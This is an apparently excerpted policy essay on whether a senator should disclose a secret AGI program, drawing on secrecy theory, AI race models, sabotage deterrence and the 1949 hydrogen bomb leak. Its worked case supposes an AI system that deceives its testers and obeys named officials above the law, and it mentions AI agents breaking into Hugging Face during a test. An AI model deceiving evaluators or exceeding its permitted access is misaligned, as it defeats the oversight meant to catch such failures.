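Much of the evidence in Harris and Harris comes from unnamed sources. Lab insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights, and one researcher described a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because of all the spying. Their public examples include a Chinese group's phishing of OpenAI employees, a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, and state-backed hackers who obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key. Together these examples show that China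 tries hard to infiltrate American companies and sometimes succeeds, but not that it is inside every company. They are even weaker evidence about a special access program at a government site.

The answer also differs from fact to fact, and a rival could easily know more about how to build the system than about what is wrong with it. China might infer that the program exists, as Flyorov inferred the American bomb project from missing papers. It might also have obtained the training method before the contract made the method secret. It is less likely to know about the two deceptions, because even the officials in charge of the program haven't heard about them.

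Even a rival that has the information may not trust it, just as Beria distrusted the British report on the bomb. A US senator's public confirmation would be much harder to dismiss. The claim about spying also applies mostly to China. A smaller state, or an American competitor of the company involved, would probably learn more from the announcement than Chinese intelligence would.

The senator could ask counterintelligence officials whether they have found intrusions. If they have, the case for keeping the stolen facts from the public would be weaker. A report of no intrusions would be only weak evidence that nothing was stolen, because officials can report only the intrusions they have detected.

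### When secrecy loses its claim

Political theorists have approached the problem from another side, by asking when a democratic government is entitled to a secret in the first place.

Dennis Thompson's article *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) starts from a conflict. Citizens can't hold officials to account for things they don't know about, yet some policies that citizens would support can't work in the open. Thompson's solution is to require that the decision to keep something secret be public. Voters can debate whether police should use unmarked cars, for example, without learning which cars they are.

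By this test the Pentagon has some right to keep the program secret, since Congress passed the law on special access programs in public and a congressional commission openly proposed a race to AGI. The test clearly allows the Pentagon to withhold details of the site's security, but not the fact that the system obeys named individuals, because no public body has ever debated whether the government may build an AI that answers to particular people whatever the law requires. Congress could hold that debate in general terms without confirming that any such system exists.

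*Deep Secrecy* (2010), by the law professor David Pozen, distinguishes shallow secrets from deep ones. A secret is shallow if outsiders know the government is withholding something but don't know what, and deep if they don't know it is withholding anything. Pozen treats depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. The AGI program is a deep secret from the public and a shallower one from the full defense committees, which may know that some details are missing. The deceptions are deeper still, because even the program's superiors don't know to ask about them.

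A warning could do some good even if it gave few details. Reporters and other members of Congress can't request records of a program unless they suspect it exists, and courts rarely rule on a question nobody has brought to them.

Rahul Sagar is more skeptical of people who disclose secrets. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), he accepts that official oversight is weak, because presidents largely control what their overseers see and the public can't easily check overseers who work in private. But he doesn't think leakers are a reliable remedy, because they often have only some of the relevant information and may have partisan or personal motives. The public usually can't judge those motives because it doesn't know who the leakers are. He would accept a disclosure that reveals an abuse of public authority and is backed by clear and convincing evidence. It should also avoid disproportionate danger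 to public safety, reveal no more than necessary, and come from someone willing to be identified.

A senator who speaks openly meets the last condition, and voters can remove a senator but not an anonymous official. The account of the deceptions lacks sufficient evidence because it rests on one remark by one person. A machine deceiving its testers also isn't in itself an abuse of authority, though hiding the deception from superiors might be. The arrangement with the named officials looks much more like an abuse, but the senator would still want to see a document before telling the country about it.

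### What the warnings of September 2026 produced

Congress's response to a series of public AI warnings in September 2026 is the best recent evidence of how fast it can move. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, quit on September 8 and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down, and The Straits Times reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed within hours.

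Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that members of Congress began to react the day after Coxon quit. Representative Anna Paulina Luna proposed a special session on AI. Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI that his subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and Senator Richard Blumenthal demanded information about it. Senator Bernie Sanders invited his colleagues to a private briefing the following week. According to Stan, the speakers were to be the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the break-in. None of the big AI companies was on the program.

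Legislation was much harder to achieve. On September 14 President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", although the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was working with Democrats on a bill about catastrophic risks (Los Angeles Times, *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*, 2026). The ten House members who complained about OpenAI's slow discovery asked their leaders to take up AI legislation immediately, but the House left a day early for the election campaign. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the Senate talks had stalled by September 29.

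That same day Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Senate to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can stop. Ted Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). Three weeks earlier Cruz had said of the AI threat on television, "This is scary stuff." A legislator's alarm about AI may therefore not predict how they will act on a particular bill. Republican senators blocked a second safety bill in the same month.

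The members who did want legislation disagreed about the remedy. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a proposal by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Hawley wanted to make companies liable for damage done by reckless design. At his hearing on September 30, he said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The warnings had persuaded many people that something was wrong, but those people didn't agree on what to ask for.

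*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, so some of those voters may have been thinking about their electricity bills. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly and inform Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Representative Lori Trahan was still reworking the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on advanced models, without a commitment from its Republican co-author.

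By early December 2026, no federal law on the safety of advanced AI models appears to have passed. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new rules, found that the bipartisan federal proposals had yet to become law. Congress did pass a bill on data centers, but it does not regulate how AI systems behave. The bill, which Trump signed on December 3, speeds up permits for energy and infrastructure projects and requires new data centers to have plans to cover the cost of their extra electricity demand or build their own supply (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*).

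States were more active. On September 9, one day after Coxon quit, California's governor signed laws on certifying AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. That was too soon for Coxon's warning to have caused them. In any case, a state would have little hope of regulating a classified federal program.

AI may advance a lot in three months, which is a short time for Congress. Amodei wrote on September 12 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. If six months is right, the Congress that convenes in January 2027 will have about ten weeks to act before that danger arrives.

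A different disclosure that autumn had quicker results. On October 29 The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive at Megaspeed, a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Lau and colleagues report that on November 16 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule aimed at a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad, and a week later put Megaspeed on its list of companies subject to export restrictions. The department had already spent months investigating Megaspeed, so the article was not the only cause. But Commerce officials had a specific company to act against and the legal power to do so without a vote in Congress.

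The senator's warning would resemble the Nvidia story in some ways. It would concern one identifiable program, which the Secretary of Defense could order paused. Congress funds the program, so it could stop it without regulating a whole industry. But the executive branch would have to give the order to pause, and it also runs the program, under a president who has called such fears a hoax.

Passing the pending bills might not solve that problem. The FRONTIER Act, as Crowell & Moring describe it, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work, including purely internal use of a model, when it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Even if that power covered a Pentagon contractor, the Secretary would have to use it against a program run by another member of the president's Cabinet.

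## Estimating how rival states would respond

Foreign governments would hear a public warning at the same time as Congress, and some could act on it faster. A rival could speed up its own AGI work, attack or sabotage the secret program, or seek an agreement with Washington. It could also combine these responses, for example by opening talks while speeding up its own work. Each response depends on different beliefs about the program, so a disclosure could make one more likely and another less likely.

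### What a rival would need to learn

A rival's leaders would race harder only if they believed that more effort would help. Fact 2 in the worked case, that the American system does most of its own research, would encourage them. They would also need a rough idea of how their program compares with the American one. If their laboratories were far behind and the American system was improving quickly, extra money might buy them only a more dangerous system.

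Rival leaders would need more conviction to attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash asked whether AGI development could tempt states into war. Clark (2025) quotes part of their answer in *Import AI 430*. Leaders might gamble on force if they expected AGI to leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying them. They would also have to believe that an attack could prevent this without starting a general war that might be just as fatal. Finally, they would need a target, and fact 5 would give them one because it covers the site and the gap in its security.

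A rival would seek an agreement only if it thought that it shared the danger and that Washington would keep its promises. Fact 4, the two deceptions, is relevant to the danger because a rival building a similar system might have the same problem. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, used game theory to argue that shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation. *The IAEA Solution* describes one possible bargain, in which the state that is behind gives up a technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being ahead is worth a lot, though, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is the right size. None of the six facts would show whether Washington would comply, so a rival would want a way to check.

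A rival might also do none of these things. Under a strategy that RAND calls "AGI Rideout," the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an enemy's AI weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Another country could adopt the same strategy after hearing the senator.

### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

In the best-known model of an AI race, competitors behave more dangerously when they know more about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, with every value between 0 and a maximum µ equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's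 AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability µ controls how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is small, a team can overcome almost any disadvantage by dropping its precautions, but when µ is large, a weak team usually loses however reckless it is.

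Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. If there are two teams and neither knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The team stops lowering its safety when the gain equals the loss, so s = µ/(2e), up to a limit of 1.

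If µ is 2 and enmity is 1, two ignorant teams take full precautions, and the chance of disaster is zero. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to this state of ignorance, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. A program whose system already does most of its own research is no longer in that state.

If each team knows only its own capability, the equilibrium is s = c/(1 + e), again up to a limit of 1. With these numbers, each team sets its safety at half its capability. A strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway, while a weak team has to risk more to compete.

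If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team sets its safety at the gap in capability divided by the enmity, e. At an enmity of 1, the weaker team drops all its precautions because defeat would be as bad for it as a disaster. The stronger team can then keep only as much safety as its lead allows. The table shows the chance of disaster that the formulas give for three pairs of teams, and the average over all possible pairs.

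| Stronger team's capability | Weaker team's capability | Chance of disaster if each knows only its own | Chance of disaster if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.7 | 10% | 90% |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 40% | 80% |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 40% | 0% |
| Average of all pairs | | 33% | 42% |

Openness adds the most risk when two capable teams discover that they are nearly level, because each might have been careful if it had assumed it was comfortably ahead. When the gap is wide, openness reduces risk because the leader sees that it can take its time. With these numbers, openness is safer in the half of all pairs where the weaker team has less than half the stronger team's capability. It is worse on average because it adds more risk to close races than it removes from the others.

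This result depends on µ and on the enmity between the teams. If enmity falls to 0.5 and µ to 1, the average chance of disaster is 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when each knows both teams' capabilities. So even in this model, a senator can't assume that secrecy between rivals is safer. Two states that could tolerate each other's success might be safer if each knew the other's capability.

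Adding a third team also raises the chance of disaster, from 42 to 53 percent with µ at 2, enmity at 1 and all capabilities public. A disclosure that persuaded another country to start its own program could therefore do harm even if existing rivals ignored it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries. Few of them were probably serious contenders, but a government that wanted to enter the race might not have to start from nothing.

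### When information lowers the risk

A later model reaches a more hopeful conclusion about openness by adding luck. In the earlier one, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker competitor win sometimes. They considered two states, and if k is a state's capability minus its safety, the first state's chance of winning is

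exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)).

The number m is the "decisiveness" of the race, meaning how reliably a small lead produces a win. Suppose two states are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1, a tenth of the full range. Its chance of winning rises from 50 to 55 percent if m is 2, which is a small gain for the extra danger, and to 99 percent if m is 50.

As m becomes very large, the model turns into the earlier one, and at high enmity public knowledge of capabilities is again more dangerous than private knowledge, but public knowledge becomes safer as m falls. In one set of simulations, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the switch came at an m of about 6, where the same small cut in safety would raise a state's chance from 50 to 65 percent.

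The switch happens because a state's response to luck depends on what it knows. Two states that know they are level have the strongest motive to cut corners, but this motive weakens quickly once a small lead no longer guarantees a win. A weak state that doesn't know its rival's position becomes careful more slowly, since it knows only that it is probably behind and keeps taking risks. If m falls close to zero, no state takes risks in either condition.

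Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to show the danger of private knowledge. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by rapidly building more missiles. By 1961, when it learned that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think a credible Soviet account of its real capabilities might have prevented the race.

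The senator's warning could correct a similar mistake if a rival believed the American program was going well. But the other historical cases in the paper show that much depends on the gap between rivals. Most countries that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have accepted a treaty against building nuclear weapons. South Africa, which hid its program, assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 without prompting its rivals to build their own. These cases fit the model but don't test it, since South Africa's neighbors might not have been able to build a bomb even if they had known about the program.

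### Which assumptions fit AGI

The two models differ most over luck, and AGI could resemble either. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect early research to be a matter of luck and the final stages to be decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments had much better estimates and were spending heavily, and the Americans later conducted the first test despite the worry that it might ignite the atmosphere.

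Fact 2 suggests that the AGI race is in a decisive stage, since a system that speeds up its own development could turn a lead of weeks into a much longer one. But if the crucial training method was a lucky find, a rival with more staff and chips might still search for years without finding it. The senator doesn't know which description is right. Rivals would act on what they believe, and disclosing fact 2 would probably persuade them that a small lead is decisive. Disclosure could therefore create the conditions in which public knowledge does the most harm.

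The models also differ over whose carelessness can cause a disaster. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's can. Emery-Xu and colleagues start with the same assumption but then let the loser's carelessness contribute up to half of the risk. This increases the danger whatever the states know, because each state bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness and so takes fewer precautions. The second assumption fits AGI better because a system can do harm before its developer has won the race, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

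The two papers also differ in how much they assume each side fears a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team fears it equally. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race between a democracy and an autocracy that fears disasters less. In that race, the democracy takes fewer precautions than it would against another democracy. An American program might likewise take fewer precautions if its managers believed China was less cautious, even if they were wrong.

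Both models assume that each team knows exactly how dangerous its own choices are, so they leave out an important possibility, that news about danger could change a team's mind. Fact 4 is news of this kind. A rival that learned of the deceptions would have more reason to fear an American victory, and in both models a team has more reason to try to win when its opponent is less safe, unless enmity is at its maximum. But the rival might also start to doubt its own tests, which would be a reason to slow down. Neither model can show which effect would be stronger.

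*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in a simulated race by pairing participants and having them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more money, but it also built up a risk of loss that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The paper concludes that unsafe choices can come from early habits, the opponent's behavior and the fear of falling behind, as well as from a taste for risk. The participants were not governments, and each risked a private loss, whereas a real race could bring a shared catastrophe. Still, the result suggests that a rival's leaders may react to the news that they are behind more strongly than a calculation of their chances would justify.

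Not every state that is behind will gamble on a risky technology. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, waits to use it until it has caught up with the leader. Because responses therefore differ by country, the senator would want to estimate how far each serious rival is from the American program and how much its leaders would mind an American success.

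### Attack and sabotage

A rival that can't catch up may try to stop the program instead. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, studied when a state starts a war to prevent an opponent from becoming stronger. If everyone can see a state's decision to build a powerful weapon, the threat of preventive war deters it from building, and peace holds. If the state can build in secret, it may hope to present its rivals with a finished weapon. The rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the weapon exists.

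New weapons take time to add to a state's strength. In a reply on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist David Lake called this lag the model's key innovation because it gives a rival time to start a preventive war. His example was the 2003 Iraq War, in which the United States attacked a government that turned out to have no active nuclear weapons program.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how a disclosure could lead a rival to attack. Suppose the rival thinks that a finished American AGI would do it 100 units of harm, that an attack would stop the program half the time, and that attacking would do it 20 units of harm. Attacking is worthwhile if the rival is more than 40 percent sure that the program is real, because at 40 percent the expected harm avoided (0.4 × 0.5 × 100) equals the 20 units of harm from attacking. If its spies' reports leave it 25 percent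 sure, it would hold back. A US senator's public statement could make it nearly certain, and attacking would then be worthwhile.

This is consistent with the finding that openness keeps the peace, because openness works by discouraging a state from starting to build. The program in the worked case has already started, so a disclosure would remove rivals' doubt while the shift in power was still under way. It would make the peace more secure if Washington then paused the program in a way that others could verify. If Washington carried on, rivals would know that the program was real and that they had limited time to stop it.

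Secrecy doesn't remove the danger of an attack, however, because a rival that was 45 percent sure would already have reason to act. A US denial would do little to reassure it, since a government with a secret program would issue the same denial. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a Spanish-language posting of the research by Burdette and Demelash, uncertainty about AGI could either strengthen the pressure to attack or discourage leaders from taking great risks. A senator who removed the uncertainty could therefore make an attack either more or less likely.

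Sabotage would be a less drastic option than war. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and the AI executive Alexandr Wang argued that states would threaten to sabotage each other's bids for superintelligence. They called this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might secretly spoil a training run or, at the extreme, physically damage a data center. It would have a motive whether it feared that its rival would lose control of a powerful AI or that its rival would keep control and use the AI for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage.

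The program in the worked case could alarm other states for both reasons, since its system deceives its testers and obeys a few officials. If Hendrycks and his coauthors are right, the senator's warning might make American leaders more careful, because they would know that rivals were watching, but it might also provoke sabotage.

Critics doubt that states could see enough to make the threat work, an objection raised in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. A missile silo is hard to hide, but a data center running a dangerous new system can look much like one running an ordinary system. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* identifies a similar weakness in an earlier proposal for a treaty that signatories would enforce with airstrikes. Such a treaty assumes that outsiders can monitor AI progress and interrupt it in time.

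The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports restraint for other reasons, arguing that racing sacrifices some safety and makes a state's opponents more likely to race too.

The objection about observability matters to the senator because a public warning would partly solve the problem it describes. Rivals would no longer have to infer from power lines and chip purchases that the program existed. They still wouldn't know how close the program was to its next version unless the senator told them, and revealing that date would help a saboteur nearly as much as revealing the program's location.

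### What a state gains and loses by revealing a capability

Governments sometimes reveal secret weapons on purpose. *Conceal or Reveal?*, by Green and Long, examines this choice for clandestine capabilities, their term for those that work only while they stay secret. Revealing one lets an adversary develop countermeasures. A capability kept hidden may help win a war, but it can't deter one because the adversary doesn't know the real balance of power.

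Green and Long found that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they might be able to duplicate it, presumably because they would still have another if the adversary defeated the one they revealed. States are also more likely to reveal one when they doubt that the adversary could respond effectively.

An AGI program does poorly by both standards. The senator has no reason to think the government has a second such system. A capable rival could also respond in several ways, such as recruiting the program's staff, attacking its site or funding its own program. Rivals could also copy the technology, which matters more for software than for a submarine. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) discusses the risk that a revealed technology will spread.

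The gain in deterrence would also be smaller than usual. A government that wants to impress an adversary shows that its weapon works, but the senator would be announcing that the system deceives its testers. The adversary might conclude that American commanders would never dare to use it, or that they might use it and lose control. The adversary would probably believe the senator more readily than a boasting official, because the senator's statement would embarrass the government that made the system.

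Mahnken points out in *Selective Disclosure* that a state can reveal part of a capability to provoke its competitors into spending money on countermeasures they only half understand. For most weapons, this would help the disclosing state. But the most obvious countermeasure to AGI is another AGI program, so a rival's panicked spending could increase the danger for everyone.

### What a rival knows and what confirmation adds

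The senator also has to distinguish what a rival's intelligence service already knows from what a public statement would add. If a rival's leaders learn about the program from their spies, they can choose to do nothing, because few people know they had a choice. Once a US senator has confirmed the program on television, the rival's generals can cite it in their budget requests, and its leaders have to explain why they had not already started their own program. This is true even of a government that censors its press, because it still has to satisfy its own military and party officials.

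Sputnik's launch is the closest case in the literature on technology races. The United States and the Soviet Union each knew that the other had a satellite program, and President Eisenhower had chosen not to hurry the American one. As Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, the launch in October 1957 surprised American policymakers, and Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed satellite project. The first American satellite followed in January 1958. From 1964 to 1966, the United States spent more than 4 percent of its federal budget on NASA.

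We can't tell from Sputnik how much of the American response came from publicity alone, because Washington had underestimated Soviet progress and the launch gave officials new information as well as embarrassing them in public. The Soviet reaction to American hydrogen bomb announcements in 1950 is a useful comparison, since Soviet spies had already passed on early American designs.

Public confirmation can also make an agreement easier. Two governments can't openly negotiate limits on a program that one of them denies having, and neither can easily defend concessions to its own officials if they don't know what their country would get in return. Other countries, including many that hadn't known about the program, could also press for talks.

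A rival's behavior may help the senator predict how it would respond to public confirmation of the program. Suppose American intelligence believes that Chinese leaders have had reports of the program for a year and that China's spending on AGI hasn't changed. The leaders may doubt the reports, as Beria doubted the British report on the atomic bomb, and a public statement would then remove the doubt holding them back. Or China may already be moving as fast as its chip supply allows, which would fit Kokotajlo's view that rivals race about as hard as they can regardless. In that case, the statement would do little to speed it up. Spending would be unchanged in both cases, so the senator would have to ask what the Chinese leaders believe and what limits their program.

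## What followed when a senator revealed the hydrogen bomb project

On November 1, 1949, Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado was arguing for more secrecy when he told a television audience that American scientists were trying to build a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki. Three months later, President Truman announced that the work would continue. Johnson's disclosure is the nearest American precedent for the decision in the worked case.

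### From the Soviet test to Truman's announcement

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, and the United States soon detected its radioactive residue. Wellerstein (2021), in *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold*, recounts that Truman at first wanted to keep the discovery quiet to avoid frightening Americans and their allies. His advisers talked him out of it, arguing that Moscow would probably announce the test soon anyway and that the United States would look better if it calmly showed that it already knew. One of these advisers was David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the nuclear weapons program.

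They may have been wrong about Moscow. The Soviet government said nothing until Truman spoke, and Holloway thinks the test might have stayed secret if the Americans had not had a detection system ready in time. Truman's statement of September 23 was short. It referred to an "atomic explosion" without saying whether it was a bomb, and it claimed that experts had expected something of the kind. (The US Navy had expected a Soviet bomb in 1965 and the Army in 1960, according to Correll (2015).)

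Officials immediately began arguing in secret about how to respond. Some wanted a hydrogen bomb, which would use an atomic explosion to fuse forms of hydrogen and could be made almost as large as its designers liked. Truman had not heard of it until October 1949. On October 5 Lewis Strauss, one of Lilienthal's fellow commissioners, proposed an intensive effort to build one. On October 30 the commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against it. They called the bomb a potential weapon of genocide and said that a crash program would take resources from the atomic bomb, that nobody knew whether the new weapon could work, and that such weapons would endanger the United States more than the Soviet Union because so many Americans lived in large coastal cities.

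According to the physicist Herbert York's article *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, opponents thought that the United States could not persuade anyone else to forgo the weapon unless it did so first. Supporters replied that the Soviets would eventually build a hydrogen bomb, so restraint would mean choosing to become a second-class power. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that several leading scientists had changed their minds more than once since the war. Enrico Fermi condemned the bomb as evil that October but reluctantly concluded that the United States would have to develop it if the Soviets did.

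Johnson revealed the hydrogen bomb project on *Court of Current Issues*, a show that staged debates as trials. He belonged to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the atomic program for Congress and was pushing hard for the hydrogen bomb. The debate that night was about whether there was too much secrecy in the program, and Johnson testified that there was not. Michael Amrine, a science journalist playing one of the lawyers, asked why the government should not release its work on reactors if the Soviets already knew how to build them. Johnson replied that the real secret was a "superbomb", and that scientists "want one that has a thousand times the effect of that terrible bomb". He said this was what they were so anxious to tell the world.

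Hardly anyone noticed Johnson's disclosure at first. A monitoring company sent the Atomic Energy Commission a transcript, but the story did not spread until The Washington Post put it on the front page on November 18. Truman saw Lilienthal that day, cursed Johnson and the Joint Committee, and demanded that the committee stop its leaks, but more followed. On January 31, 1950, Truman announced that he had directed the commission to continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. A top secret version of the directive added one clause forbidding the release of any further official information about the bomb without his approval.

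### What Johnson gave away

The public had already been told that a superbomb might be possible. Goncharov notes in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* that the London *Times* reported in October 1945 that the physicist Marcus Oliphant thought a bomb could be a thousand times as powerful as existing ones. In July 1948, an American science magazine published an article headed "Superbomb Is Possible." When the Post questioned him, Johnson said that everything he had told viewers came from public sources and simple logic. Wellerstein calls this plainly false. He is right about most of the broadcast, but the "thousand times" figure had been in print for four years. Johnson added confirmation, as a member of the committee that oversaw the program, that the government was trying to build such a bomb.

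Time reported that his round figure had also alerted Washington's amateur physicists, and that the Hiroshima bomb was thought to have released no more than 10 percent of the energy in its fuel. If it released about 10 percent, a perfectly efficient version would be only ten times as powerful, so a factor of a thousand suggested a different reaction. People in Washington were soon talking about hydrogen. A senator describing an AI system could make the same mistake by giving an exact speed or cost, because an expert can use the number to rule out methods that could not have produced it.

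Johnson also claimed that American scientists already had a bomb six times as effective as the one dropped on Nagasaki. That exaggerated the stockpile in late 1949, although designs tested in 1948 would eventually make the claim roughly true. A rival that believed him would have overestimated the American arsenal.

The most specific secret Johnson revealed was that the Soviets had tested a plutonium bomb. Truman had carefully avoided saying that it was a bomb at all. Wellerstein explains that the word "plutonium" showed fairly plainly that the United States had analyzed radioactive material from the explosion, not just detected the shock on seismographs. A government that knows how its tests are detected has a better chance of hiding the next one. Few viewers are likely to have recognized the word's importance, and Johnson may not have either.

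Johnson could be cautious. When Amrine raised the possibility of using radioactive material as a weapon, Johnson treated the subject as a military secret, though the government's Smyth Report had discussed it publicly in 1945. Yet he revealed information that Truman had withheld. The senator in the worked case would find it just as hard to tell secret information from public information while answering questions live.

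### Whether he meant to do it

After reading the transcript, Wellerstein rejects the idea that Johnson leaked the secret deliberately. Johnson's remarks look to him like a rambling attempt to win an argument. There is some reason to suspect a deliberate leak, and Wellerstein finds the idea tempting. Johnson's committee wanted the hydrogen bomb, and publicity turned out to help the bomb's supporters.

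The circumstances favor his reading. Johnson did nothing to make sure anyone repeated the story, and it could easily have disappeared. His remarks about plutonium, and about American spies hearing "not a whisper" from the Soviet Union, did not help the case for building a bigger bomb. If he had planned to publicize the superbomb, he would hardly have introduced it as proof that scientists talk too much. The Post's editorial writers wondered whether he thought the FBI had cleared the whole audience. None of this rules out a mixed motive, since Johnson may have known he was close to revealing a secret and not minded doing so.

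If Johnson revealed the project by accident, the episode is poor evidence of how well a legislator could word a planned disclosure. It is better evidence of how other people react, because Truman, Congress and the Soviet leaders had to deal with the news whether or not he meant to reveal it.

### A public debate with most of the arguments missing

Wellerstein says the debate became public the day the Post's story ran. People inside and outside the government argued over whether to build the bomb, which they could not have done before. Anyone who thinks citizens should have some say in such a decision would count this as a gain, though it came from a senator who opposed openness.

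The gain was limited, though. The public had about ten weeks before Truman decided, and Johnson had publicized the weapon's power but not the advisers' case against it. Galison and Bernstein describe the debate up to January 1950 as "largely secret" even with the leaks, and report that many scientists still complained after the decision that secrecy prevented public discussion. Truman's order of silence then cut off the official information that a better discussion would have needed.

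A few weeks after learning that the Soviets had the atomic bomb, people outside the secret program heard that a vastly stronger bomb might be possible. Unsurprisingly, many wanted it. Wellerstein describes the public and Congress as extremely favorable, though he cites no poll. Correll reports that both parties in Congress overwhelmingly approved once Truman had decided to develop it, while the atomic scientists and much of the press vehemently disagreed.

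### Whether the leak forced Truman's decision

The evidence that Johnson's remark influenced Truman's decision comes from the diary of Lilienthal, who argued against the bomb to the end. Lilienthal recorded Truman as saying that "we could have had all this re-examination quietly" if Johnson had not made his remark. Truman said there had since been so much excited talk, in Congress and elsewhere, that he had no real alternative but to go ahead. Wellerstein concludes that the leak probably pushed Truman to decide, and *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) likewise says that the publicity prompted the January order.

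Correll's account of January 31 gives a different reason. Truman asked Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defense whether the Soviets could develop a hydrogen bomb. When they said the Soviets probably could, Truman answered, "In that case, we have no choice."

The two remarks are compatible, since Truman could feel pressure from both Moscow and Congress, but they have different implications for the leak. If the Soviet threat was enough by itself, Truman would have approved the bomb without Johnson's disclosure. That seems likely, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff and both secretaries wanted to proceed, and so did Johnson's committee, which would have kept pressing in private. Truman was also speaking to a man whose advice he was about to reject, and blaming an absent senator was a considerate way to do it.

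The leak more plausibly sped up Truman's decision and ruled out a slower course. Without it, he might have taken longer, or approved some research while quietly sounding out Moscow about mutual restraint, though we don't know that he would have done either. But he said he had lost the chance of a quiet review, and a legislator should count that loss as a harm of disclosure even when the final decision would have been the same.

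### The Soviet response

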